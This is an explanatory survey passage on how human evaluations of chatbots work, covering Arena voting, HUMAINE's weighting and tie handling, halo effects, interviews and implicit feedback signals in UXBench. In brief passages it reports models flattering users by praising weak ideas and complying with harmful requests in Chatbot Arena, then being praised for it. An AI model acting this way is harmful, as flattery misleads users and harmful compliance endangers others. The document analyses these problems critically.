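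Testing on the site also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they trained a model with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. As the operators noted, ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so this does not show that human voters would have noticed the same improvement.

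Some models appear more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI each took part in 34% of contests, while no model from the startup Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The University of Michigan (2025) reported research in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, while Glicko, a rating system from competitive gaming, worked better when the numbers were uneven. LMArena has since added a reweighting step to its published ranking code so that models with fewer contests are treated fairly.

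None of these repairs changes who votes. Arena's voters are people who choose to visit, and Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) argue in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that such a group cannot represent the public. They also object that votes often follow very short exchanges and that a single vote doesn't record the reasons for it.

### HUMAINE

Petrova and colleagues built their own benchmark, HUMAINE, to fix these problems. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that recruited participants are better than volunteers.

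Researchers recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US and sorted them into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics. Each country had three age groups and four ethnic groups. The political groups were supporters of five parties in the UK, and Democrats, Republicans and independents in the US. A person could belong to several groups and take part once for each.

Participants chose any topic they liked and talked to two of the study's 28 models, which appeared side by side without names. Each message went to both models, and their answers appeared at the same time. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. A language model flagged lazy messages, such as single words, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. The task took about 15 minutes.

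Each participant then answered five questions by picking one model or a tie. Four covered separate qualities, which the researchers had derived from a pilot study, and the fifth asked for an overall winner. An algorithm chose which models to compare, favouring pairs whose result was hard to predict, since comparing a very strong model with a very weak one adds little information.

To calculate the scores, Petrova and colleagues gave each model a general skill for each question, plus an adjustment for each group. They then weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data. For example, suppose a model's skill is 0.2 above its average with one group and 0.2 below it with another. If the sample has equal numbers of both, the adjustments cancel out. If the first group makes up 60% of the population and the second 40%, the model gains 0.04 (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2).

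A model's published score is the number of points it is expected to win if compared once with each of the 27 others, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a Chinese model, was second. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, followed in a close group with xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart.

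All five of these models date from 2025, and Prolific adds new ones to its live leaderboard as companies release them, so the ranking is a snapshot. On Arena's November 2026 board, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95th, still ahead of the other four, which is some evidence that the two benchmarks measure related things. But Magistral Medium was 293rd, more than 100 places below any of the others.

That gap could be due to differences between the voters, Arena's style correction, the length of the conversations or the topics people chose. Younger voters on Arena are unlikely to explain it, because HUMAINE's youngest participants liked Magistral more than older participants did.

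Census weighting can correct for the proportions of age groups, ethnic groups and political affiliations, but not for traits the researchers did not measure. People who sign up for paid online studies are self-selected too, and may be more comfortable with computers than others their age. They also had to think of a topic because they were being paid to, whereas Arena's visitors usually arrive with their own question.

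### What ties do to a score

HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in 10% of their judgements about the overall winner, but in 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety. The basic Bradley-Terry formula has no room for ties. Davidson's extension, which HUMAINE uses, adds a third term:

P(first wins) = a / (a + b + v√(ab))

P(tie) = v√(ab) / (a + b + v√(ab))

The number v measures how readily people declare a tie on a given question. When v is 0, the formula is the same as before. The square root makes ties most likely when a and b are equal. If both are 1, the probability of a tie is v / (2 + v), so a tie rate of 10% corresponds to a v of about 0.22, and a rate of 65% to about 3.7.

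Now let the first model be twice as strong as the second, with a = 2 and b = 1:

| | No ties (v = 0) | 10% ties between equals (v ≈ 0.22) | 65% ties between equals (v ≈ 3.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model wins | 66.7% | 60.3% | 24.2% |
| Tie | 0% | 9.5% | 63.6% |
| Weaker model wins | 33.3% | 30.2% | 12.1% |
| Stronger model's points per contest | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The stronger model wins twice as often as the weaker one in all three columns, but its average points per contest fall towards 0.5 as ties become more common. With the same advantage over each of its 27 opponents in HUMAINE, it would score about 17.6 points at the lower tie rate and 15.1 at the higher one, compared with 13.5 for an average model. Close trust scores therefore don't show that the models are nearly equal in trustworthiness. More ties also mean that it takes more data to find a difference. The stronger model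 would need about 36 contests at the lower tie rate, and about 95 at the higher one, for its average to be two standard errors above 0.5.

These columns match HUMAINE only approximately, because its tie rates cover all the pairs of models it compared, including unequal ones, which tie slightly less often than equal ones.

The formula can't explain why people chose "tie" so often on trust. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little basis for judging trust. Most of the conversations were requests for information, and sports and cooking were among the most common subjects. Someone who has just compared two recipes for lentil soup may choose "tie" to mean that both models are trustworthy, that they can't tell, or that the question doesn't apply. A separate "does not apply" button would at least have distinguished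 the third meaning from the other two. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing qualities like trust in conversations designed to reveal them, such as those about sensitive topics or high-stakes decisions.

### Seeing two answers at once

People ordinarily see one answer at a time, so a comparison can make them care about differences that would never have affected them. Someone may find a three-paragraph answer adequate on its own, and notice that it lacks an example only when another answer beside it has one.

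The usual defence of comparing answers is that it is easier than rating them. To rate answers out of 5, a person has to invent a standard and apply it consistently, but in a comparison they can judge each answer against the other. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an article introducing the benchmark, calls comparison "proven to be more reliable" than rating but gives no evidence. The claim is plausible, but even if people agreed perfectly about which answer looks better side by side, this might be weak evidence of which model they would be happier to use alone.

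Some newer designs compare models under conditions closer to ordinary use. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes during users' everyday chats. Users occasionally see two answers side by side, and the software then suggests continuing with the model they preferred. The ranking corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

Arena has moved in the same direction. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two random models, and in May it began to count these votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The questions in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve programming. The new votes had two biases, which Arena now corrects for. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.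 Perhaps a similar style felt like a smoother continuation. If so, the second bias partly reflects real user experience, since people get used to a model, and a comparison between two unfamiliar models doesn't capture that.

HUMAINE's design is further from ordinary use because every message goes to both models. The advantage is that both models face the same person, topic and wording, so neither can win because its user happened to ask easier questions. Petrova and colleagues argue that separate conversations would soon diverge. If one model gave a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, the user's next questions would differ, and the final choice would partly reflect those differences.

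How a model steers a conversation is part of what it is like to use. Suppose a participant asks two models for a curry recipe. One asks how many people are coming, and the other gives a recipe for four. If the participant replies "six" to both, the first model can carry on, but the second has to guess what the number means. If the reply is "make it for six people", both can respond, and the second model benefits from the first model's question. The same would happen with medical advice, where people often leave out symptoms. If one model asked about them, the participant's answer would give both models the missing facts, and the benchmark would understate the value of asking.

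The three-turn minimum has a similar effect on a model that resolves the user's request in one turn. The user has to continue the conversation anyway, so the quick answer saves them no time.

Researchers could instead have each person discuss the same problem with both models in separate conversations, in random order. This would let each model lead the conversation in its own way, but it would take longer, and people would start the second conversation knowing what the first model had told them. HALIE's approach, in which most people used only one model, avoids that problem but needs many more participants because differences between people add noise to the comparison.

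## One quality or many

A preference vote shows which model someone liked better, but not why. That model may have been more accurate, friendlier, or faster. To find out, researchers usually ask people to judge several qualities separately, which only works if people can tell those qualities apart.

### Success minus costs

Researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s with spoken dialogue systems, which answered questions about things like train times. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) describes two such systems, both of which misheard a caller who wanted to leave from Torino. One checked what it had heard before going on: "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" The other put its guess into the next question: "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?" The first system completed more requests, but its conversations were about twice as long. Researchers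 had no way to work out whether the completed requests or the length of the conversations mattered more.

PARADISE uses people's satisfaction ratings to decide. It models performance as task success minus weighted costs:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

The kappa statistic, κ, measures task success by how well the facts established in the conversation, such as the departure city and time, match the facts the task required. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the time taken, the number of utterances, or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N converts each quantity to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its average, which puts seconds and utterances on the same scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from multiple linear regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the users' ratings.

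Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers. Task success had a weight of 0.40, and repairs, which counted against a system, had a weight of 0.78. The first system was 0.24 standard deviations above average on task success but 0.69 above average on repair utterances. Its performance was 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44. The second system scored +0.44, even though it failed more often. With so few callers, the difference was not statistically significant.

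The total number of utterances received no weight, partly because its correlation with repairs was 0.91. When two measures are this closely correlated, regression can't show which of them users care about, a problem that also affects ratings of language models.

According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), only task success and the number of repetitions significantly predicted satisfaction in a regression of this kind. The survey also reports that PARADISE could not distinguish between different groups of users. Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights from one system to another. Their measure of success also gives the same credit for a slow train as for an express. It needs a list of facts that the conversation should establish, which a request for a wedding speech does not have.

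### Thirty ratings and four factors

PARADISE treats satisfaction as a single number and looks for its causes, but questionnaires can divide the experience into several qualities. In the User Experience Questionnaire, which Laugwitz, Held and Schrepp published in 2008, people rate a product on 26 scales, each between two opposite words. Their ratings are combined into scores for six qualities: attractiveness, perspicuity (how easy the product is to understand), efficiency, dependability, stimulation and novelty. Attractiveness is the overall impression, the next three are pragmatic qualities, and the last two are hedonic. None of the six covers whether users believe what the product tells them, which matters much more for a chatbot than for a spreadsheet.

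For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues derived a new set of qualities from a pilot study. They recruited 514 people who were representative of the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each person did six everyday tasks:

- following up on a job application
- planning a week's meals around dietary restrictions
- planning a trip through Europe
- learning about a complex topic, day trading
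- thinking of creative gifts
- deciding which product to buy

Participants used a different model for each task, in random order, and sent at least four messages per conversation. The six models included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Participants then rated 30 aspects of the experience. Seven were broad, such as helpfulness and trustworthiness, and 21 were specific, such as tone, memory for context and cultural awareness. The other two were the model's speed and whether the person would use it again.

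Petrova and colleagues used factor analysis to find out how many opinions lay behind these 30 ratings. The method starts from correlations between ratings. If people who call a model useful nearly always call it effective too, both ratings probably reflect one underlying opinion, which statisticians call a factor. If ratings of its tone vary independently of both, tone needs its own factor.

Each rating has a loading on each factor, which shows how strongly the two are related. With only one factor, the expected correlation between two ratings is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Software searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations, but researchers have to interpret and name each factor themselves, based on the ratings that load heavily on it.

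They also have to decide how many factors to keep. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a single rating does, and four factors passed this test. Solutions with three or five factors were impossible because they explained more than 100% of the variation in some ratings.

Petrova and colleagues also tested their own five-part theory, which treated task effectiveness and reasoning as separate qualities. The estimated correlation between the two was 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, and an estimate like this is a sign that the data cannot separate the two factors. Participants apparently did not distinguish between how well a model reasoned and how well it completed the task.

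The four qualities in the final benchmark are:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety

As evidence for the groups of ratings, Petrova and colleagues report high values of Cronbach's alpha, from 0.89 to 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Alpha measures how closely the ratings within a group move together. The high values show that the ratings within each group belong together, but not that the groups are separate. If every pair of the 30 ratings had a correlation of 0.65, any eight ratings would have an alpha of 0.94.

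The choice of four was also partly a matter of judgement. Petrova and colleagues say that effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness had largely merged into one, yet the benchmark scores adaptiveness separately from task performance. They describe the final list as a balance between statistical support and useful distinctions.

Some of the overlap may also come from how people use rating scales. A generous person gives high marks for everything, so all 30 ratings rise together even if that person can tell the qualities apart.

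### One overall impression

Participants' five final answers in the main benchmark overlap heavily. Generosity can't explain this, because participants choose between two models and can't favour both. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and 23,707 people up to June 2026, reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in the five answers. If all five loaded on it equally, each loading would be about 0.81, and any two answers would correlate at about 0.65. The pattern was almost identical in both countries and across age and ethnic groups.

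Prolific attributes this to a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, after he found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were implausibly similar. A HUMAINE participant might enjoy a joke in one model's first reply, decide they like that model, and then also choose it for reasoning and trust. Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern among outside raters who read transcripts.

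The overlap has other possible explanations. A capable model may really be better at several things at once, since understanding a question helps it both to answer correctly and to keep the conversation on track. The questions also overlap in meaning, and the fifth asks for the overall winner, which should agree with the other four if people answer sensibly. Correlations alone can't show how much of the 65% is a halo effect.

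At least some of the remaining variation is meaningful, however. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes that had a clear winner by how the answers on the four qualities compared with the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, the winner also won on all four qualities, or on three with one tie. In another 41%, the winner won on fewer qualities, such as writing, and tied on the rest. In the remaining 17%, the participant preferred the losing model on at least one quality. Participants most often trusted the losing model more in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion.

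People also said they were slightly more likely to use the winner again when they had preferred it on every quality. They rated that likelihood 4.52 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.27 when they had preferred its rival on at least one quality. An overall vote would not show this difference.

Predicting separate qualities first did not make the overall choice easier to predict. Prolific trained software to predict people's choices from a language model's scores and measurable features of their conversations, such as length and hedging. One version predicted the winner directly, while another predicted the winner on each of the four qualities and then combined the results. Neither exceeded about 66% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

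This ceiling and the 65% of variation explained by one factor measure different things, although Prolific thinks it is probably no coincidence that they are so close. If people always preferred the shorter reply, software could predict every choice, even if their answers about trust had little in common with their answers about style. All five answers could also agree perfectly but depend on something the software can't detect, such as whether the advice suited the person's situation.

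### Qualities in users' own words

HUMAINE's participants can only judge the qualities on the researchers' list, whereas people in an interview can bring up others. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLUE, a system that uses a language model as the interviewer so that thousands of people can take part.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chatted for 10 to 15 minutes about anything they liked with one of six models, without being told which. The interviewer, which ran on GPT-4o and could read the chat, then asked them about it. The researchers collected 1,989 sessions in December 2024 and January 2025. Software filtered out incomplete sessions, nonsensical answers and answers that seemed to come from a chatbot, which left 1,206 sessions.

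The interviews were only partly open. The interviewer had instructions to cover whether the model had understood the request, met the person's needs and been credible, what the person thought of it in general and how it could improve, and to ask for a rating from 1 to 5. The interviewer could ask up to two follow-up questions on each point. It often skipped credibility, which came up in only 37% of the interviews that the researchers checked.

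More specific qualities emerged from the answers. Software discarded uninformative replies such as "nothing much", extracted opinions from the rest, and converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Opinions with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a clustering program could group them. A language model then read ten examples from each group and summarised what they had in common.

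Some of the resulting topics have no obvious place among HUMAINE's four qualities. People wanted up-to-date information, pictures of the places they had asked about, and follow-up questions that would make the answers more personal. They also complained about length, with one saying "the bot talks too much". Some people enjoyed seeing the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 displays before it answers, while others wanted to be able to turn the display off.

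The number of people who mention a topic is a poor measure of its importance, because people don't mention everything that matters to them. Someone who got instant answers may not think to praise the speed, but would have complained about a two-minute wait.

CLUE also converted the answers into scores of 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good). The models averaged 2.60 for understanding the request, 2.36 for credibility, 2.29 for meeting the person's needs and 1.97 for general impressions. When the interviewer asked for a rating out of 5, however, the average was 4.58. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest score for general impressions, 1.68, but its rating matched the average of 4.58.

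Liu and colleagues conclude that people rate leniently and that interviews get closer to their real opinions. This may be partly right, but the software that converted interview answers into scores could also have been too harsh. It might give a 2 to someone who calls a chatbot helpful but a little wordy, even if that person is quite happy with it. When the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, their scores correlated with the software's at 0.66 to 0.83. The two sets of scores therefore mostly agreed on which answers were more positive, but the software's could still have been too low overall.

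The six models' scores differed little, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. CLUE is more useful for finding out what to ask about than for ranking models.

### Speed and delay

A transcript doesn't show how long a reply took to appear. In research on video streaming, engineers have long used technical measurements such as buffering time, as well as the content, to predict viewers' ratings. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models in *QoNext*. They first surveyed users about what affected their experience and chose five factors from the answers: accuracy, information density, output speed, the length of any pause, and the position of the pause.

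Their participants read 54 prepared questions and watched an answer to each appear piece by piece, rather than chatting with a model. Each answer was either accurate or clearly flawed, and either concise or padded. The text appeared at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 seconds per token, with a pause of 3, 5 or 7 seconds at the start or partway through. An English answer had 300 to 400 characters, so it would have taken roughly a second at the fastest setting and eight to ten seconds at the slowest, plus the pause. More than 70 people gave 15,768 sets of ratings for content, responsiveness and overall impression.

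Accuracy had the largest effect on ratings. Inaccurate answers rarely scored well, however quickly they appeared. Speed had the second-largest effect, and ratings dropped sharply at the slowest setting. People mostly tolerated a 3-second pause, but a 7-second pause led to many more low ratings. Where the pause came made little difference.

Across the experiment, overall ratings correlated at 0.93 with content ratings and 0.47 with responsiveness ratings. The weakest correlation was between content and responsiveness ratings, so people could evidently approve of an answer's content while disapproving of its speed.

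This experiment is a better test for a halo effect than HUMAINE's data. The researchers set accuracy and speed independently, so good answers were not also faster. If people had judged each quality on its own, the two ratings should have been unrelated. Instead, they had a weak positive correlation, which is what a modest halo would produce. But speed and accuracy are unusually easy to tell apart, so the experiment can't show whether people would be as good at separating, say, trustworthiness from style.

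The ranking of the factors also depends on how much the study varied each one. Guo and colleagues deliberately made the differences in content large enough for people to notice. In ordinary use, people miss many errors, and a subtle mistake may not affect their experience. If the slowest answers had taken two minutes instead of ten seconds, speed might have ranked first.

In HUMAINE, participants sometimes chose a slow model because its answers were richer. Prolific quotes complaints about one winning model that was "sending one word at a time" and "VERY slow". A low score for speed can therefore be accurate without affecting the overall vote.

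### The model's traits and the user's experience

In QoNext, accuracy and speed are properties of the reply, and the ratings are people's reactions to it. The names of many qualities can refer to either a property or a reaction. "Warm", for example, can mean that a reply expresses sympathy or that the reader felt cared for.

Software can measure a model's traits without involving the user. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduced an open-source toolkit for measuring the personality traits that models exhibit. One of its motivations was concern over the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. A developer could use such a tool to notice that a new version of a model had become more effusive than the last one, but would have to find out separately whether users liked the change.

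Suppose someone tells a model that their dog has died and asks how to cancel its insurance. The model offers condolences, adds that grief is a sign of how much they loved the dog, and then explains how to cancel. One person finds this comforting. Another, who has been talking about the dog all day and wants to get the paperwork over with, finds the sympathy cloying. Both have read the same words, so a score for the warmth of the reply has to be the same for both, but they might rate their experiences a 5 and a 1. The average, 3, is what the model would also get for a reply that left both indifferent.

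Real users differ in this way too. The young carers who tried Carebot disagreed about whether it was too practical. In QoNext, concise answers scored better on average than padded ones, but their ratings varied more. Guo and colleagues attribute this to some people finding dense text hard work. HUMAINE's participants praised certain models for thoroughness and complained about walls of text from the same models.

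A benchmark that scores only traits has to assume how much of each trait is good. This is reasonable for a trait that nearly everyone dislikes, such as repeating the same sentence, but not for warmth. Trait scores can still reveal things that users wouldn't report. For example, a user who has just been flattered may describe the model as understanding, and only reading the reply would show that it had praised a weak idea.

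Measuring both the warmth of a model's wording and how many users call it cloying is more informative than measuring only one. If the replies have become warmer and more people call the model cloying, its developer has a good idea of what to change. If more people call it cloying but the wording is no warmer than before, the cause may be something else, such as a new group of users who mostly want help with paperwork.

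### Finding out what to fix

Separate scores help identify a model's weaknesses even when they add little to predicting the overall winner. In the original HUMAINE results, Grok 3 ranked second of 28 models for task performance but only eighth for both communication style and fluidity. Magistral Medium ranked second for fluidity, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust. The two models ranked close together overall, but their developers would have needed to improve different qualities. The trust ranking is the least certain of these because participants so often declared a tie on that question.

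In Prolific's later results, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, received top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but ended up in the bottom half of the preference ranking. Prolific's explanation is that they came across as careful and clinical, and that people preferred replies that felt more alive. A developer who saw only the overall ranking might have tried to make the answers more accurate, even though accuracy was not the problem.

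A strong score on one quality was also rarely enough to put a model at the top. Most of the leading models scored well on all four qualities without being the best on any. One exception was Claude Fable 5, which entered the ranking in fourth place out of 51 with the highest score for fluidity but middling scores for task performance.

The halo effect limits how literally anyone can take such profiles. A model whose long replies annoy people may also get lower trust scores, and its developer could spend months on safety training when shorter replies would have solved the problem. Comments in users' own words, like those CLUE collects, can help catch this mistake. A more reliable check is to change one thing, such as the length of the replies, and have people compare the old and new versions. If trust scores rise along with style scores, the halo effect probably caused at least part of the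 low trust scores.

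## What users' behaviour reveals

Ratings, votes and interviews depend on asking people what they think, and nobody asks most people who use a chatbot at home. Their conversations still contain some evidence of what the experience was like. For example, someone who asks the same question three times is probably not getting what they need.

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user deliberately gives a reply, such as by clicking a like or dislike button. Researchers who treat a dislike as evidence about the reply have to assume that the user was judging the reply and not, say, a slow connection. If they use the clicks to draw conclusions about users in general, they also have to assume that people who click resemble people who don't.

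Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as rephrasing a question or leaving, that researchers read as a sign of whether the user is satisfied. Users are usually just trying to get something done, so researchers have to assume that each behaviour has one usual cause.

### Six signs of dissatisfaction

UXBench is the main attempt to build a benchmark on signals like these. Hong and colleagues at Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University drew its 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 conversations with a Chinese assistant that people use for information, chat and role play. The users had joined a voluntary programme and agreed to let researchers study their logs.

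Clicks alone would have given the researchers little to work with, since clicking a button does almost nothing for the user. They therefore looked at what people did just before and after clicking dislike, and searched for the same behaviour in other conversations. In a sample of 40,000 conversations, they found six signs of dissatisfaction:

| Signal | What the user did | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Sent nearly the same message again | 10,337 |
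| Rephrase | Asked again in different words | 4,773 |
| Skim | Replied too soon to have read the answer properly | 756 |
| Complain | Objected to the answer | 199 |
| Dismiss | Brushed the answer aside | 187 |
| Dislike | Clicked the dislike button | 65 |

Software searched for set phrases to find the complaints and dismissals, and compared each message's wording with that of the previous message to find the repeats and rephrasings. A language model then checked the matches.

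Repeats and rephrasings make up 93% of these signals, but people may repeat a request because they liked the response. For example, someone who enjoys the model's jokes might type "another one" after each. The language model's check should catch obvious cases like this, but it is based only on the transcript.

### The skim rule

A reply counts as skimmed if the next message arrives within 30 seconds and at under 0.15 seconds per character of the reply. If t is the time in seconds and L is the reply's length in characters, both conditions must hold:

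t / L < 0.15 and t < 30

The first condition gives a limit of 0.15 seconds per character, or 15 seconds for a reply of 100 characters. This limit reaches 30 seconds at 200 characters, so only the 30-second limit matters for longer replies. In the part of UXBench that tests whether models can predict users' verdicts, replies with negative feedback averaged 836 characters and those with positive feedback 748, so for a typical reply a skim is a follow-up within 30 seconds.

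The rule for identifying skimmers is much stricter for long replies. A reader must cover about 7 characters per second to count as a skimmer of a 100-character reply, but about 27 for an 800-character reply. Someone who answers the longer reply after 40 seconds has covered 20 characters per second and probably skipped much of it, but the rule doesn't count them as a skimmer. It is therefore likely to miss many of the people who gave up on a long-winded answer.

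The skimming rule can also count people who read everything as skimmers. If timing starts only once the whole reply is on screen, someone who read the text as it appeared may be ready to respond at once. Hong and colleagues chose the thresholds using skims that came before explicit dislikes, so the rule may work better for people who click feedback buttons than for those who don't.

### From conversations to test cases

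UXBench has three parts. In the first, a model predicts whether the user was satisfied with each of 2,000 replies, half of which received positive feedback and half negative. In the second, it writes better replies to 4,900 requests whose original replies drew explicit negative feedback. In the third, it responds to 500 complaints.

To select the cases, software first removed personal details and unsafe content. One language model then proposed conversations that showed a failure, and another scored each from 1 to 5 for completeness, credibility, representativeness, severity and how faithfully it matched the user's signal. To pass, a case needed an average of at least 4 and no score below 3. More automated checks and a review by human experts followed.

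This process should remove accidental clicks. But scoring for severity favours serious failures over mild irritation, which may be much more common. A model may also reject a complaint because it can't identify what bothered the user.

For UXBench Pro, Hong and colleagues started with 71,221 conversations containing explicit negative feedback and had language models debate each one that remained after cleaning. One model argued for keeping the case, and three critics considered whether the request was a meaningful challenge, whether the reply was actually deficient, and whether the case would separate strong models from weak ones. One confident objection was enough to reject a case. The debates kept 58.5% of the conversations, rejected 32.7%, and flagged most of the rest as having little value.

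The purpose was to remove requests that were ambiguous or impossible to answer. That makes the test fairer to the models, but a user who asks an ambiguous question and gets a useless answer has still had a bad experience. Leaving these requests out also gives models less credit for asking what the user meant.

### What went wrong

Verbosity, unfinished tasks and misunderstood requests together made up 70.6% of the 1,000 UXBench cases with negative feedback. In UXBench Pro, they made up 63.8%. Factual errors accounted for 6.8% in UXBench Pro, a smaller share than in UXBench, but this doesn't show that the assistant became more accurate, because the two benchmarks selected their cases differently.

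The verbosity label is hard to interpret. Replies with negative feedback were only about 12% longer on average than those with positive feedback, and "comprehensive detail" was one of the most common reasons the labelling model gave for a reply's success, at 13.7%. People may object to unwanted detail more than to length itself. The label may also partly reflect the method, because the model had to name a failure for every reply with negative feedback. If the real reason was not visible in the transcript, the model could always label an 800-character answer too long.

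The figures also describe only one assistant, and another company's product might give shorter answers and misunderstand more requests. Even so, both benchmarks suggest that correcting only factual errors would not address most of the recorded dissatisfaction.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

A user who follows up quickly may be absorbed in the conversation. A cook who asks how to roast a chicken might see the oven temperature in the first line and immediately ask, "Is that for a fan oven?" They have skipped the rest of the reply for now because the first line was useful. In role play, a fast response may show that the user is enjoying the story. A bored user can reply just as quickly, so researchers would have to read the follow-up to tell them apart.

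Sharing is just as ambiguous, but UXBench Pro counts copying and sharing as positive when it describes how a user tends to give feedback. Someone who sends 50 messages in a month and shares two absurd replies with friends as a joke, but never clicks anything else, would count as a lenient user. Asking for a new version of a reply counts as negative, even if the reply was a poem that the user liked and they wanted another.

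Silence is the hardest behaviour to interpret, because a person who gets the right train time and closes the app leaves the same record as one who gives up and looks it up elsewhere. Hong and colleagues looked at 2,000 complaints and found that over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to fix the problem. This suggests that poor attempts drive people away, but the evidence would be stronger with a comparison to good ones. Many people may also leave after a good attempt because they have what they wanted.

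Return visits would help separate these cases. If the person with the train time comes back the next day with another question, they were probably satisfied. But people also return to a product because their employer requires it or they know of no alternative.

### Reading the next message

A user's next message often contains more information than a click. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi looked for feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where many people were testing the models.

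Researchers labelled the feedback in every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Praise such as "Great job!" counted as positive. Feedback was negative if the user rephrased the request, pointed out an error, explained how to correct one or asked for missing information. More than half of the messages later in conversations contained feedback, and very little of it was positive.

Judging satisfaction from users' follow-up messages probably makes people look less satisfied than they were. Someone who gets a good answer often leaves without saying anything, so the people still talking are more likely to have a problem. Asking for more information can also show interest. A user who asks "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" may be pleased with the plot and want to put it in a report.

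Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (kappa 0.70). Judging how well a conversation went seems to be harder. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports a kappa of only 0.13 for interaction quality among people who labelled conversations for a study of the same name by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, flagged only 36% of the messages that Liu and colleagues had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none, though newer models may do better.

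Even sincere praise can be misleading. In the Chatbot Arena conversations, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many were attempts to get a model to do something harmful. Users praised the model for complying. These users may well have been satisfied, so the praise is valid evidence of their experience, but a developer who rewarded every reply that drew praise would train the model to comply with harmful requests. In WildChat, by contrast, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests.

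Liu and colleagues also tested whether negative feedback could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had objected to, either with the user's feedback or from the original request alone. They then trained a small model, Vicuna-7b, on each set of rewrites from WildChat. Training on the rewrites that used feedback led to a higher score on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short questions (6.86 compared with 6.38), but a lower score on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests (23.4 compared with 28.0). The researchers concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal to learn from.

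Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful but that automated judges fail to detect its benefit. They planted errors in good replies, for example by changing a command that deleted inactive accounts into one that deleted every account. They then had models revise the replies with and without feedback. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, a stronger Gemini model judged that revision better in 54.6% of cases.

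With feedback from real conversations, the judge did even worse, choosing the revision that addressed the user's complaint in 34% of cases. This result is less certain because another model labelled whether each revision addressed the complaint. Its labels agreed well with a human check on the planted errors (kappa = 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (kappa = 0.24).

Some feedback reveals more about the user than about the reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A language model classified only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. The vegan remark is noise for training a general model, but it is relevant to measuring experience because it shows that this person couldn't use the first recipe. That doesn't mean the recipe was bad or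 that the model should have guessed.

### Inferring satisfaction from coding conversations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, tried to infer satisfaction throughout a conversation. They took 378 conversations about programming from the same two collections and had a DeepSeek model score each reply from 1 to 5. Human reviewers agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. They considered the quality of the reply and clues in the user's next message, such as thanks or the words "no" and "don't".

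These clues are reasonable but easy to misread, especially in programming. "Don't use a loop" may be a new instruction from someone who is happy with the code so far. The reviewers also saw only the transcripts, so their agreement with the model doesn't show that either was right about how the users felt.

Satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer. Fixing bugs made up 11.5% to 15.1% of the tasks in conversations of two to four turns, but about a quarter in longer ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor first answers, which force users into repeated corrections. This is plausible, but difficult problems also take longer and frustrate people more, whatever the model does. The researchers acknowledge that their method may overlook users who abandon a conversation. The sample included only conversations with more than one turn, so it would miss a programmer who gave up after one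 bad answer.

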